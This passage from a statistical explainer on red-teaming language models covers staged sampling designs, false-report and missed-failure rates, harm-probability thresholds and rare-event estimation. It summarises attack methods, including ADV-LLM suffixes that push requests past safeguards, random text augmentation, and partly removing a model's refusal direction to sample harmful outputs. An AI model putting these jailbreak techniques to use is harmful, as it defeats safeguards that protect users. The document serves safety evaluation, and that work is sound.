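A stricter aim is to keep the share of false reports in a single experiment below a limit with high probability, which *Multiple testing* (2026) calls false discovery exceedance control. The values of T are enough to calculate that probability because, given the verdicts, each reported prompt is independently benign, and so a false report, with probability T. Basu and colleagues rank the items by T and report the longest list for which the chance of exceeding the limit is acceptably small.

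In the running example, the pooled rule reports 34 prompts after four draws. Their average T of 0.092 meets the 10% ceiling, but there is a 38% chance that at least four of them are benign, which would put the false share above 10%. If the team accepted only a 5% chance of exceeding that ceiling, the method of Basu and colleagues would report the six prompts with four harmful verdicts and would randomly include a seventh about a third of the time. The other prompts would need more draws.

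This drawback is greatest for small batches. Nie and Wu (2023), in *Large-scale Multiple Testing*, prove that in very large sets with a fixed share of true signals, the best rule for the FPR also keeps the actual share of false reports close to the ceiling with high probability. For a red team, though, the length of the reported list matters more than the size of the prompt set. Even with 100,000 prompts, a list of 100 reports is small enough for chance to noticeably change the share that are false.

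### The FPR and the false discovery rate

Most of the statistical literature uses the false discovery rate (FDR) instead of the FPR. For the FDR, we calculate the share of false reports in each campaign, counting it as zero if the team reports nothing, and then average the shares:

$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{\text{benign prompts reported}}{\max(\text{prompts reported},\,1)}\right]$$

The FPR divides one average by another, which gives more weight to campaigns with long lists. Suppose half of a team's campaigns report 10 prompts each and the other half report 90 each, with five benign prompts in every list. The FPR is 5/50, or 10%. The FDR is the average of 50% and 5.6%, or about 28%.

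The FPR can also be higher than the FDR. If nine campaigns in ten report nothing and the tenth reports ten prompts that are all benign, the FPR is 100% but the FDR is only 10%, because each empty list counts as having no errors. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the standard method for controlling the FDR. They ran it at a level of 5% on 100 data sets of 10,000 observations each. When the signals were rare and weak, almost all the reported items were false, yet the FDR was still about 5%.

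Nie and Wu show that this behaviour can even be optimal under an FDR ceiling. In one of their examples, a quarter of 5,000 items are very weak signals, and the FDR ceiling is 30%. The best rule by their measure reports all 5,000 items about 40% of the time and nothing otherwise. The full list is 75% false, so the FDR is about 40% of 75%, or 30%. The rule meets the ceiling without ever producing a useful list.

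SMART avoids this trick because the average T of each batch it reports is at most α in every campaign, not only on average over campaigns. Given the verdicts, the expected share of benign prompts on the list is therefore at most α in each campaign. This is why Proposition 4 and Theorem 6 bound the FDR as well as the FPR.

If no prompt in the set is failing, every report is false. The FPR is 100% for any procedure that ever reports anything, and the MDR is undefined because there is nothing to miss. The theorems still hold only because they assume that the team knows π. When π is zero, T is 1 for every prompt, so the team reports nothing. The FDR is still meaningful because it equals the probability of reporting anything. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of sets of 100 to 5,000 items with no signals, SMART kept this probability at its 5% target.

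Those simulations contained no signals and gave the procedure no basis for assuming many. A red team that assumes a π of 0.001 would do much worse. On 100,000 benign prompts, the simple rule with the bars from the running example would make about three false reports on average, and at least one in about 95% of campaigns. A well-defended model may well fail on none of the prompts, so the team should check the outputs behind a short list before concluding that the model fails.

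### Categories, individual prompts and unfinished campaigns

The ceilings apply to the set of prompts as a whole. If ten of the 100 failing prompts concern biological weapons, a team could miss all ten, find the other 90, and still meet the 10% MDR ceiling. This is a realistic worry because some kinds of failure are rarer or harder for the judge to recognise. The theorems allow failing prompts to differ in how often they fail, provided that T accounts for the mixture. But the MDR is then an average over the mixture, so no individual failing prompt is guaranteed a 90% chance of appearing on the list, and the prompts that fail least often are the most likely to be missed.

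False reports can also be concentrated in one part of the data. In *Simultaneous inference*, Efron (2008) reanalysed a comparison of brain scans from six dyslexic and six other children at 15,443 locations. His analysis of the whole brain, with an FDR ceiling of 10%, reported 198 locations, nine of them in the back half. When he analysed the halves separately, he reported 281 locations in the front half and none in the back. All nine reports from the back half could be false and still make up less than 5% of the 198.

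A team that wants a bound for each category can run the procedure separately on each one, with its own π. If the bounds hold in every category, they also hold for the whole set, because the expected counts add up. However, π and the verdict rates are harder to estimate from a few hundred prompts than from 100,000. Efron notes the same problem with small classes and suggests borrowing information from the full data set. The bounds apply only to the prompts the team tested, so a low MDR is not evidence that the team thought of the right prompts.

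The budget may also run out while some prompts are undecided. The proof for the MDR requires every failing prompt to be either on the list or in the dropped pile, and an undecided prompt is in neither. Suppose the team in the running example follows the simple rule but has to stop after four draws per prompt. By then it has, on average, reported 12.5 failing prompts and dropped 6.25, which leaves about 81 undecided, along with some 7,750 benign prompts. If the team leaves the undecided prompts off the list, its FPR is 6% but its MDR is 87.5%. If it reports them all, its MDR is 6.25% but its FPR is about 99%.

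Some other methods let the team stop at any time and still control false reports. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) describes one that needs no π. It works for independent streams of data, and for dependent streams under a further condition, but it has no corresponding bound on missed failures.

### When the team has to estimate T

Proposition 4 and Theorem 6 don't cover the practical version of SMART, which estimates π and the behaviour of failing prompts from the first stage and keeps those estimates for the rest of the campaign.

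Wang and colleagues do prove one result about it, Proposition 7. They assume that the noise is Gaussian, that there are finitely many possible signal strengths, all at least some minimum distance from zero, and that the estimated strengths are reasonably close to the true ones. Then, with as high a probability as we like, there is a stage after which the estimated T stays close to the true one, and the gap shrinks exponentially as stages are added. This happens because the true T goes to 0 or 1 with enough measurements, and even a rough estimate goes to the same value.

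But a staged search makes most of its decisions early. In the running example, the team drops 92% of the prompts at the fourth draw. Knowing that the estimates eventually become accurate is of little use for a prompt the team has already dropped. So Proposition 7 is, as Wang and colleagues present it, a reason to think the method is sensible, but the evidence for the practical version's error rates comes from simulations.

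Those simulations are mostly encouraging. Wang and colleagues used 100,000 items and ceilings of 5% on both rates, and averaged the results of 100 runs for each setting. The version with estimated quantities kept the FPR at its target. But when only 1% of the items were signals and those signals were weak, its MDR was slightly above 5%, which they attribute to estimation errors in the first stage. A second set of simulations used fairly strong signals and varied their share from 1% to 10%. At the low end of that range, the FPR was mildly inflated instead, and the MDR stayed below its ceiling. It's therefore hard to know in advance which rate will exceed its ceiling.

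Even the rarest signals in these simulations were ten times as common as the failing prompts in the running example. Yes/no verdicts also make the estimation harder. After one draw per prompt, the team has only the total number of harmful verdicts to work with, about 2,048 in the example. The 100 failing prompts add only 48 more than 100 benign ones would, while chance variation in the total has a standard deviation of about 45. Even a team that knew the 2% rate for benign prompts exactly could hardly tell a π of 0.001 from a π of zero.

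More draws in the first stage help a great deal. The team needs at least three draws per prompt to separate its three unknowns, π and the two verdict rates. With four draws, about 31 failing prompts and only three benign ones get three or more harmful verdicts, so the failing group begins to stand out. Making all four draws before estimating anything has very little downside in this example.

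## How much testing does staged elimination save?

In the running example, the simple rule uses about 453,500 draws to search 100,000 prompts. A fixed design, which gives every prompt the same number of draws, needs 1.2 million to meet the same two ceilings. The staged search therefore uses 62% fewer draws.

Almost all of the simple rule's draws go to benign prompts, most of which need only four.

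| Verdicts when testing stops | Benign prompts | Draws each | Total draws |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 safe | 92,145 | 4 | 368,600 |
| 1 harmful, 9 safe | 6,663 | 10 | 66,600 |
| 2 harmful, 13 safe | 922 | 15 | 13,800 |
| Anything else | 170 | mostly 21 or more | 3,700 |

The failing prompts take longer, about 7.7 draws each on average, but there are only 100 of them, so they add fewer than 800 draws.

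The smallest fixed design that works takes 12 draws per prompt and reports a prompt if at least four of the verdicts are harmful. Its two error probabilities come from the binomial distribution:

$$P(\text{missed} \mid \text{failing}) = \frac{1+12+66+220}{2^{12}} = 7.3\%$$

$$P(\text{reported} \mid \text{benign}) = \sum_{k=4}^{12} \binom{12}{k}\, 0.02^k\, 0.98^{12-k} \approx 0.00007$$

On average, the team reports 92.7 failing prompts and seven benign ones, for an FPR of 7.0%. Eleven draws are not enough, because with a cutoff of four harmful verdicts the team misses 11.3% of the failing prompts, and with a cutoff of three it reports about 117 benign prompts, more than half of its list.

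The team can get nearly all of the saving without checking the verdicts after every draw. It could make four draws on every prompt and drop those with four safe verdicts. It could then make nine more draws on each of the roughly 7,850 prompts that remain and report those with at least four harmful verdicts out of 13. This procedure has an MDR of 9.3% and an FPR of 8.3%. It takes about 470,600 draws, only 4% more than the simple rule, and the team waits for results only twice.

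*Signal Recovery with Multistage Tests and Without Sparsity Constraints* (2023) proves that, for very large sets, a multistage test can match the average sample size of the best sequential test, even when signals are common. The test limits the chance of making more than a set number of errors, which is a stricter aim than controlling the FPR and the MDR.

In this example, with ties broken at random, the pooled rule saves only about 7,000 draws, or 1.5%, compared with the simple rule. Like the simple rule, it can't drop any prompts before the fourth draw, and by then the team has already made 400,000 draws. Its main advantage comes right after that, when it drops about 925 of the tied prompts early.

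### Why rare failures don't make the search much more expensive

The cost of a staged search depends mainly on how quickly the evidence builds up on a benign prompt. It is easiest to follow the natural logarithm of L, because each verdict then adds a fixed amount instead of multiplying. A safe verdict changes log L by −0.673 and a harmful one by +3.219. The average change per draw is

$$\text{benign: } 0.98(-0.673) + 0.02(3.219) = -0.595$$

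$$\text{failing: } 0.5(-0.673) + 0.5(3.219) = +1.273$$

In absolute value, these averages are the Kullback-Leibler divergences D(F₀‖F₁) and D(F₁‖F₀), respectively, where F₀ is the distribution of verdicts for benign prompts and F₁ is the distribution for failing prompts. The larger the divergence, the fewer verdicts it takes to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

The simple rule drops a prompt once L falls to 0.1, so log L must fall from 0 to −2.303. At 0.595 per draw, this takes 3.87 draws on average. A bound that Wang and colleagues use in one of their proofs gives the same minimum for benign prompts when both error rates are exactly at their ceilings, and a minimum of about 6.3 draws for failing prompts. No procedure that treats all prompts alike can therefore meet the ceilings with fewer than about 387,000 draws. The simple rule uses 17% more than that because log L overshoots the threshold.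 Each safe verdict lowers log L by 0.673, so the overshoot is at most 0.673, and a benign prompt takes at most 5.0 draws on average.

The failing share, π, has almost no effect on how many draws the simple rule needs. Rarer failures raise the upper bar, but few benign prompts get near it. A fixed design, however, has to gather enough evidence to clear the upper bar on every prompt, including the benign ones. If π were 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the simple rule would still need about 4.5 draws per prompt, while the smallest fixed design would need 17, with a cutoff of six harmful verdicts. The saving would rise from 62% to 73%.

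Malloy and Nowak prove a version of this for very large sets. Their aim is exact recovery, which means a list with no errors of either kind. If there are *s* signals among *p* items and signals are rare, the average number of measurements per item has to be at least roughly

$$\text{fixed design: } \frac{\log p}{D(F_1\|F_0)} \qquad\qquad \text{sequential design: } \frac{\log s}{D(F_0\|F_1)}$$

A fixed design needs log *p* because it has to keep all of the nearly *p* uninteresting items off the list. In a sequential design, only the few items that look like signals need that much evidence. The rest need just enough for the team to drop them without losing any of the *s* signals, so the chance of losing each signal has to be well below 1/*s*. Sequential thresholding, which drops at least half of the uninteresting items in each round, reaches this limit as the set grows.

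With 100 signals among 100,000 items, log *s* is 40% of log *p*. For Gaussian readings with the same noise level, the two divergences are equal, so the formulas suggest a saving of 60%. With yes/no verdicts, the divergences can differ. In the running example, the larger divergence is in the fixed design's denominator, which makes the saving much smaller. The formulas give 9.0 draws per prompt for the fixed design and 7.7 for staged elimination.

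Haupt and colleagues express the same advantage in terms of signal strength. By their formula, 100 signals among 100,000 items must be about 3.7 above the noise in a fixed design with one reading per item and a noise standard deviation of 1. With the same measurement budget, distilled sensing requires only that signal strength grow with the number of items, however slowly.

A team that tolerates some errors doesn't need log *s* either. If it may miss 10% of the failing prompts, the chance of losing each one can stay at 10% however many there are. Wang and colleagues work with the sum of the FPR and the MDR. Their lower bound says that this sum is at least η for any multistage procedure whose average number of draws per prompt is no more than

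$$\frac{\log(1/4\eta)}{\max\{D(F_0\|F_1),\, D(F_1\|F_0)\}}$$

SMART also has a proven upper bound on its average number of draws. If both ceilings shrink slowly as the set grows, this average grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/α divided by the *smaller* divergence. The proof bounds the average number of draws under the simple rule, then uses the fact that SMART stops at least as early. The two bounds grow at the same rate but can differ by a constant factor, and in the running example one divergence is 2.1 times the other.

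The lower bound does not help plan a campaign of this size. With both ceilings at 10%, η is 0.2 and the bound is 0.18 draws per prompt, but every prompt needs at least one.

Formulas for very small error rates can mislead in other ways too. *Sequential Multiple Testing* gives an example with 20 data streams in which testing stops on all of them at the same time. As the permitted error rate shrinks, the ratio of the actual sample size to the standard formula's value approaches 1, but the difference between them keeps growing because the formula omits a term proportional to the square root of the logarithm it contains. A red team would do better to calculate or simulate the sample size for its own verdict rates.

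### Simulations against other methods

Wang and colleagues also used their simulated sets of 100,000 items to compare SMART with three alternatives. The noise was independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and signal strengths were between 2 and 4.

SMART needed fewer measurements than the first alternative, the simple rule, whether it used the true parameters or estimated them. Pooling is more useful here than in the running example because there are no tied items and many items need only one or two readings.

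Distilled sensing has no setting for the two error rates, so Wang and colleagues first ran it for up to 10 rounds and recorded the rates it achieved. They then set those rates as SMART's targets, and SMART matched them with fewer measurements. The simple rule also beat distilled sensing, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from keeping earlier readings and stopping early on obvious signals, and that pooling adds some more.

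*Hunting for Significance With the False Discovery Rate* (Posch, Zehetmayer and Bauer, 2009) introduced the third alternative, the Hunt procedure. It increases the sample size for all items together and uses only the last analysis to decide which ones to report. Posch and colleagues show that researchers can keep adding data this way without raising the false discovery rate, provided that the set is large and contains some real signals. Wang and colleagues ran the procedure with two stages, so it always used 200,000 measurements. It kept the false discovery rate under 5% but not the MDR, which it was not designed to control. SMART controlled both with fewer measurements. Because the Hunt procedure drops nothing after the first stage, this comparison mostly shows the value of dropping items early.

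The signals in these simulations were much easier to recognise than the failing prompts in the running example. For Gaussian readings, the divergence is half the squared signal strength, so it ranges from 2 to 8, compared with 0.595 for a verdict on a benign prompt. One reading therefore provides as much evidence as 3 to 13 verdicts. When evidence is weaker, every method needs more measurements, but a staged search can save a larger share of them because a fixed design has to take many readings of every item.

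### Drugs, sky images and A/B tests

The drug-screening example starts from real measurements of 51,840 compounds, taken in a search for inhibitors of a peptide linked to Alzheimer's disease. The estimated share of active compounds was about 0.0007, close to the failing share in the running example. With both ceilings at 10%, SMART used 56,926 observations, or 1.1 per compound. False positives made up 8.3% of the compounds it reported, and it missed 10.8% of the active ones.

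Distilled sensing used 77,641 observations and missed no active compounds, but 99.7% of the compounds it reported were inactive. The comparison is unfair because Wang and colleagues stopped distilled sensing after about 1.5 observations per compound, enough for two rounds, and counted every survivor as a report. About a quarter of the inactive compounds survive two rounds of halving. Haupt and colleagues' original method runs for more rounds and then applies a cutoff to the last readings, which would have removed most of these compounds.

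In a second comparison, distilled sensing ran for 10 rounds. After that, 23.4% of the compounds on its list were false positives, and it had missed 2.7% of the active compounds. SMART did slightly better on both measures with 35% fewer observations.

Under the fitted model, active compounds lie more than four standard deviations above inactive ones, so a fixed design with two observations per compound would easily meet both 10% ceilings. With only one observation per compound, about two-thirds of the compounds listed as active would be false positives. SMART used 56,926 observations, 45% fewer than the 103,680 in the two-observation design. But the later observations were simulated from the fitted model, so compounds behaved exactly as the model assumed. Each first-stage observation was also the average of three laboratory measurements, so the count understates the laboratory work.

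The sky-survey example uses a real telescope image of 330,176 pixels from the Phoenix Deep Survey, to which Wang and colleagues added simulated noise. With both ceilings at 5%, SMART needed 368,796 measurements, again about 1.1 per item. Distilled sensing had the same problem as before at 1.5 measurements per pixel, where 98.6% of its list was false. After 12 rounds, its error rates were 7.2% false and 1.4% missed. SMART's were 3.2% and 0.8%, with 29% fewer measurements.

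The third example is an experiment that tracked 1,702 metrics for 22 days at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. SMART's limits were 5% for false reports and 20% for missed discoveries, and an estimated 15% of the metrics were affected. SMART made all its decisions with 3,541 measurements, about two per metric.

| Example | SMART | Comparison | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug screening, 10 rounds of distilled sensing | 67,850 | 104,308 | 35% |
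| Sky survey, 12 rounds of distilled sensing | 479,214 | 670,331 | 29% |
| A/B test, every metric on every day | 3,541 | 37,444 | 91% |

Wang and colleagues report 44,252 measurements for the full A/B test, but 1,702 metrics over 22 days would give 37,444, and the reported figure would match 26 days. Using the corrected figure only lowers the saving from 92% to 91%.

The choice of comparison matters much more. Nobody showed that a fixed design would need all 22 days to meet the same error-rate ceilings. If three days had been enough, for instance, the saving would have been 31%. Of the three examples, only the A/B test used real later measurements, but its error rates can't be checked because nobody knows which metrics the change truly affected.

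### When later draws cost more

All these savings are in numbers of measurements. In an early version of the paper, Wang and colleagues assign every measurement the same cost, regardless of stage. For a red team, later draws may well cost more. A prompt that survives the first stage has usually produced at least one output that looked harmful, and such outputs are probably longer than refusals. The team may also want a stronger judge, or a person, to check the remaining prompts.

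Suppose that each draw after the fourth costs *c* times as much as an early one. The simple rule makes about 400,000 early draws and 53,600 later ones, so its total cost, in units of one early draw, is

$$400{,}000 + 53{,}600\,c$$

The fixed design costs 1.2 million if it makes all its draws at the early price. The two designs cost the same when *c* is about 15. A human reviewer could easily cost more than that per output.

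The team can keep most of the saving by making more cheap draws before the first cut. In one design, it makes seven cheap draws on every prompt and keeps only those with at least two harmful verdicts. This loses 6.25% of the failing prompts, the same share as dropping prompts after four safe verdicts, but leaves only about 880 prompts instead of 7,850. The team then makes six expensive draws on each of these and reports the prompts with at least four harmful verdicts out of 13. The final MDR is 8.5% and the FPR is 7.8%.

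| Price of a later draw (*c*) | Saving with the simple rule | Saving with seven cheap draws first |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 62% | 41% |
| 5 | 44% | 39% |
| 10 | 22% | 37% |
| 15 | none | 35% |

The design with seven cheap draws is better once a later draw costs more than about six times as much as an early one. Neither the simple rule nor SMART adjusts for this difference by itself, because their thresholds depend on the error ceilings, not on the cost of draws.

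These figures assume that the expensive judge has the same error rates as the cheap one. A better judge would provide more evidence per draw, so the team would need fewer late draws. If the fixed design had to use the expensive judge throughout, the simple rule would save 92%. At ten times the early price, the fixed design's 1.2 million draws would cost as much as 12 million early draws, while the simple rule would cost as much as about 936,000.

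## When is a prompt benign, if enough sampling may still produce harm?

The calculations so far use two groups of prompts, each with its own fixed rate of harmful verdicts. Wang and colleagues make a similar division in their Gaussian model, where an inactive compound or an empty patch of sky has an effect of exactly zero and anything else is a signal. A prompt that could never produce harm would correspond to an effect of zero, but it's doubtful that many prompts in a red-teaming set are like that.

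Angell and colleagues ran the most direct test, in which they sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful output.

| Model | One output | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

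The share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer climbed steadily for all five models as the number of draws grew, which means that harm probabilities are spread over several orders of magnitude. If the requests came in two groups, one harmless and one that failed on half of all draws, the share would jump within the first few draws and then stay flat. The ranking of the models also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B answering fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B after a few draws but more after about 1,000 draws per request.

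Olmo-3-7B comes closest to the two-group picture, since 82% of the requests never produced a harmful output. But even 10,000 harmless outputs only rule out harm probabilities above about 0.03%, at 95% confidence, so they can't show whether the true probability is zero.

### What the wording of a prompt reveals

Reading a prompt may not show whether it will produce a harmful response. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared prompt labels with response labels. They sent 6,000 prompts once to each of seven open models and had a judge model label the responses, which gave 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. Of the prompts, 3,178 were labelled malicious in their source datasets. Only 1,535 responses were harmful, so even if malicious prompts had produced all of them, at least 93% of the responses to malicious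 prompts were safe.

That figure depends partly on definitions. Only 520 of the malicious prompts asked outright for something harmful. The rest were prompt injections, texts meant to override a model's instructions, and a model can ignore those without refusing anything. Each prompt was also sampled only once, and Angell and colleagues' results suggest that more samples would have revealed more harm.

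Which prompts failed also depended on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, 159 did so from exactly one and only 18 from all seven. A list of prompts that fail on one model is therefore a poor guide to which will fail on another model, even with the same sampling settings.

The label still carries some information. Mishra and colleagues found that prompt labels and response labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs, which implies that the prompts labelled benign produced only a few dozen of the harmful responses. A team could therefore reasonably set a higher initial failing share π for malicious-looking prompts than for the others, but it shouldn't drop or report a prompt based on its label alone.

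A team's conclusion about a prompt also applies only to its exact wording, because small changes can alter the probability of harm. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective, then estimated the harm probability of every version. Some estimates shifted by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but 28% for its most harmful rewording. Picking the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the typical effect, and 10,000 samples are too few to confirm a probability as low as one in eight million. But ordinary sampling did produce harmful outputs sooner on the rewordings with the highest estimates.

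### A threshold for the harm probability

Because so many harmful requests eventually produce a harmful output when sampled repeatedly, a prompt counts as failing only if its probability of harm exceeds a stated threshold. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar threshold to define behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose probability of producing a given behaviour exceeds the threshold. In one set of experiments, the thresholds ranged from 10% to 90%.

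A list of prompts above a harm threshold leaves out the risk from prompts below it. Suppose that 100,000 prompts each have a 0.01% probability of harm. Sampling each one once would produce about ten harmful outputs, yet none of the prompts would appear on a list with a threshold of 1%. Jones and colleagues tracked this aggregate risk separately and found that it can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

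To see how the list depends on the threshold, we need to know how harm probabilities are distributed across prompts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model them with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. Its density at a harm probability θ is proportional to

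$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$$

When *a* is below 1, the density piles up near zero. Averaging (1 − θ)^*N* over this distribution gives the share of requests that are still without a harmful output after *N* independent draws:

$$\text{share with no harm after } N \text{ draws} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\, N^{-a}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The unbroken share shrinks as a power of *N*. Ten times as many draws reduce it by 57% when *a* is 0.37, but by only 31% when *a* is 0.16, because so many requests then have tiny harm probabilities.

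Feng and colleagues fitted this model to attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Two of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini were ADV-LLM, a model trained to write a suffix that gets a request past a target's safeguards, and text augmentation, which scrambles letters and capitals at random. The fitted values of *a* and *b* are 0.16 and 0.44 for ADV-LLM, and 0.37 and 2.14 for text augmentation. We can use these values to calculate what share of the requests would count as failing at each threshold.

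| Harm-probability threshold | ADV-LLM | Text augmentation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 25% | 7% |
| 10% | 45% | 42% |
| 1% | 62% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 82% | 95% |

With text augmentation, lowering the threshold from 50% to 1% makes the list of failing requests about ten times as long. Which attack looks more dangerous also depends on the threshold. At 50%, ADV-LLM has over three times as many failing requests as text augmentation, but at 1% it has fewer. Feng and colleagues saw the same reversal in the raw success rates, where text augmentation had overtaken ADV-LLM by the fifteenth attempt.

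Given 100 attempts per request, the model predicted the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points over 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. The baseline, which took each request's observed success rate as the true one, had an error of 12.04 points. It made the two-group mistake by treating a request with no success in 100 attempts as one that could never be broken.

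The bottom rows of the table warrant caution, though. Three of the 12 combinations didn't clearly pass a test of fit, and Feng and colleagues link the misfits partly to too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. The lowest thresholds depend on the shape of the distribution near 0. Each attempt also used freshly generated attack text, so the fitted probabilities describe a request combined with an attack rather than one fixed prompt. And HarmBench contains only harmful requests, whereas only 0.1% of the imagined 100,000 prompts fail. A team would therefore have to fit its own *a* and *b*.

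### The price of a clean record

A low threshold is expensive, and it's easy to work out how expensive. Suppose the judge never errs, and call a draw clean if its output is harmless. A prompt with harm probability *q* gives *n* clean draws in a row with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. If the team drops prompts with *n* clean draws and wants to lose such a prompt at most a share γ of the time, it needs

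$$(1-q)^n \le \gamma \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{q}$$

The approximation is good when *q* is small. With γ at 10%, ln(1/γ) is 2.3, so the team needs about 2.3/*q* clean draws.

| Harm probability to catch (*q*) | Clean draws before dropping | Draws for 100,000 prompts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4 | 400,000 |
| 20% | 11 | 1.1 million |
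| 5% | 45 | 4.5 million |
| 1% | 230 | 23 million |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 230 million |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 2.3 billion |

For comparison, Angell and colleagues made about 15.7 million draws for all five models together, on only 313 requests.

Staged elimination barely helps if benign prompts never produce harm, because each one must still collect the full 230 clean draws before the team can drop it at a threshold of 1%. A fixed design that makes 230 draws on every prompt, and reports those with at least one harmful output, has the same MDR and no false reports. The staged search saves draws only on failing prompts, because it stops at the first harmful output. With 100 failing prompts, each with a 1% chance of harm per draw, it saves about 14,000 of the 23 million draws, or 0.06%.

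The pooled rule can't improve on this, because all the benign prompts have identical clean records and can't be ranked. The saving was much larger in the running example only because benign prompts there sometimes produced harmful verdicts too, and a fixed design has to allow for those on every prompt.

The formula also helps the team choose a threshold. Suppose the team expects users to send a prompt 1,000 times and will accept a 10% chance that at least one use produces harm. The probability of harm per use then has to be below about 0.0105%. To limit the chance of missing a prompt at that threshold to 10%, the team needs almost 22,000 draws with no harmful output before eliminating it, or about 22 test draws for every expected use. A prompt that a million people might send would need almost 22 million draws, which is impractical.

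So far, benign prompts have had a harm probability of zero, which is the easy case. With a threshold of 1%, a prompt with a 0.5% chance of harm per draw also counts as benign, but it has a 68% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 230 draws. A harmful output therefore doesn't prove that the prompt is failing, even if the judge labelled it correctly.

The simple rule needs far more draws when a benign prompt's harm probability is close to the threshold. To tell 0.9% from 1%, it would need about 44,000 draws on an average benign prompt, because each draw reveals almost nothing about so small a difference. The usual remedy is to leave a gap, called an indifference zone. The team might call prompts below 0.1% benign and prompts above 1% failing, and accept either decision for those in between. The simple rule then needs about 340 draws for a prompt at 0.1%, which is more than the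 earlier 230. Staging still saves draws, because a fixed design would need nearly 1,200 to meet both 10% ceilings with 100 failing prompts at 1%.

### Weak failures disappear into the average

The MDR is an average, so a team can keep it under the ceiling while missing nearly all the prompts that only occasionally produce harm. In the running example, the simple rule drops a prompt after four safe verdicts. With a perfect judge, it has a 6% chance of dropping a prompt that produces harm on half of its draws. That chance rises to 81% for a prompt that produces harm on 5% of its draws, and to 96% for one that does so on 1%.

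Suppose that 96 of the 100 failing prompts have a 50% probability of harm and the other four have a 5% probability. On average, the first cut loses six of the 96 and more than three of the four, for a total of 9.3 prompts, which is still under the 10% ceiling.

The same effect appears in the Beta model, where failure rates vary continuously. With the distribution fitted for text augmentation and a threshold of 1%, a team that drops each request after 45 clean draws, a fifth of the 230 in the table, loses 10% of the failing requests on average. The loss is this small because most failing requests fail far more than 1% of the time and are caught early. But a request right at the threshold has a 64% chance of being dropped. The team needs fewer draws only because it accepts missing more of the requests that rarely fail.

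The two error guarantees still hold when harm is a matter of degree, as long as T is correct. After *k* harmful outputs in *n* draws, the Beta model's updated distribution has parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*, and T is the probability this distribution assigns to values below the threshold. T therefore depends on the fitted shape of the whole distribution, not only on π.

Whether the average is good enough depends on how the list will be used. A team that wants to fix the prompts most likely to cause harm can accept the average MDR, because frequent failures are the least likely to be missed. A team worried about a single disastrous output should choose the lowest harm probability it cares about and apply the clean-draw formula to it. It could also report the miss rate separately for several ranges of harm probability to show where the misses occur.

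### Getting more evidence from each draw

A clean draw from a prompt that rarely fails provides almost no evidence. If the probability of harm is 0.01%, each clean draw lowers L by only 0.01%. Since the number of clean draws can't be reduced, the remaining options are to learn more from each draw or to draw from somewhere else.

The easiest improvement is to shorten the draws. Mishra and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harm in full responses. Given only the first 30% of each response, the classifiers reached roughly 85 to 95% of their full-response score. A team could cut off most refusals early, which would reduce the compute needed for each clean draw but not the number of draws required. Hajra and colleagues also discard unpromising partial responses and keep the varied ones, and found about as many failures as large-scale plain sampling with 8 to 29% of the compute. However,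 their method is designed to find harmful outputs and doesn't estimate their probability.

Graded scores can help if outputs that fall short of full harm still differ in how close they come to it. A prompt that often gets a partial answer is probably closer to producing harm than one that always gets a refusal. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes multilevel splitting, which uses these differences to break one rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one output in ten reaches the first score level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through four levels, the final event has a probability of 0.01%, but each step needs only enough samples to estimate a probability of 10%.

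This works only if the score reflects progress towards the event, and harm scores may not. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that many events of interest are naturally yes or no, such as whether an agent deleted important data. A useful score would have to rank the outputs in which nothing happened by how close they came to the event. Training a model to do that requires examples of the event, which are missing.

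Importance sampling instead draws from a modified model that misbehaves more often. The method of Angell and colleagues works roughly as follows.

1. Find the direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it, which makes the model less likely to refuse.
2. Keep the modified model close to the original, for example by letting it write only the first few words before the original takes over.
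3. Sample outputs from the modified model and have the judge label them.
4. Weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one, and average over all the samples.

In symbols, with *p* for the original model, *r* for the modified one and *h* equal to 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* outputs is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{r(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

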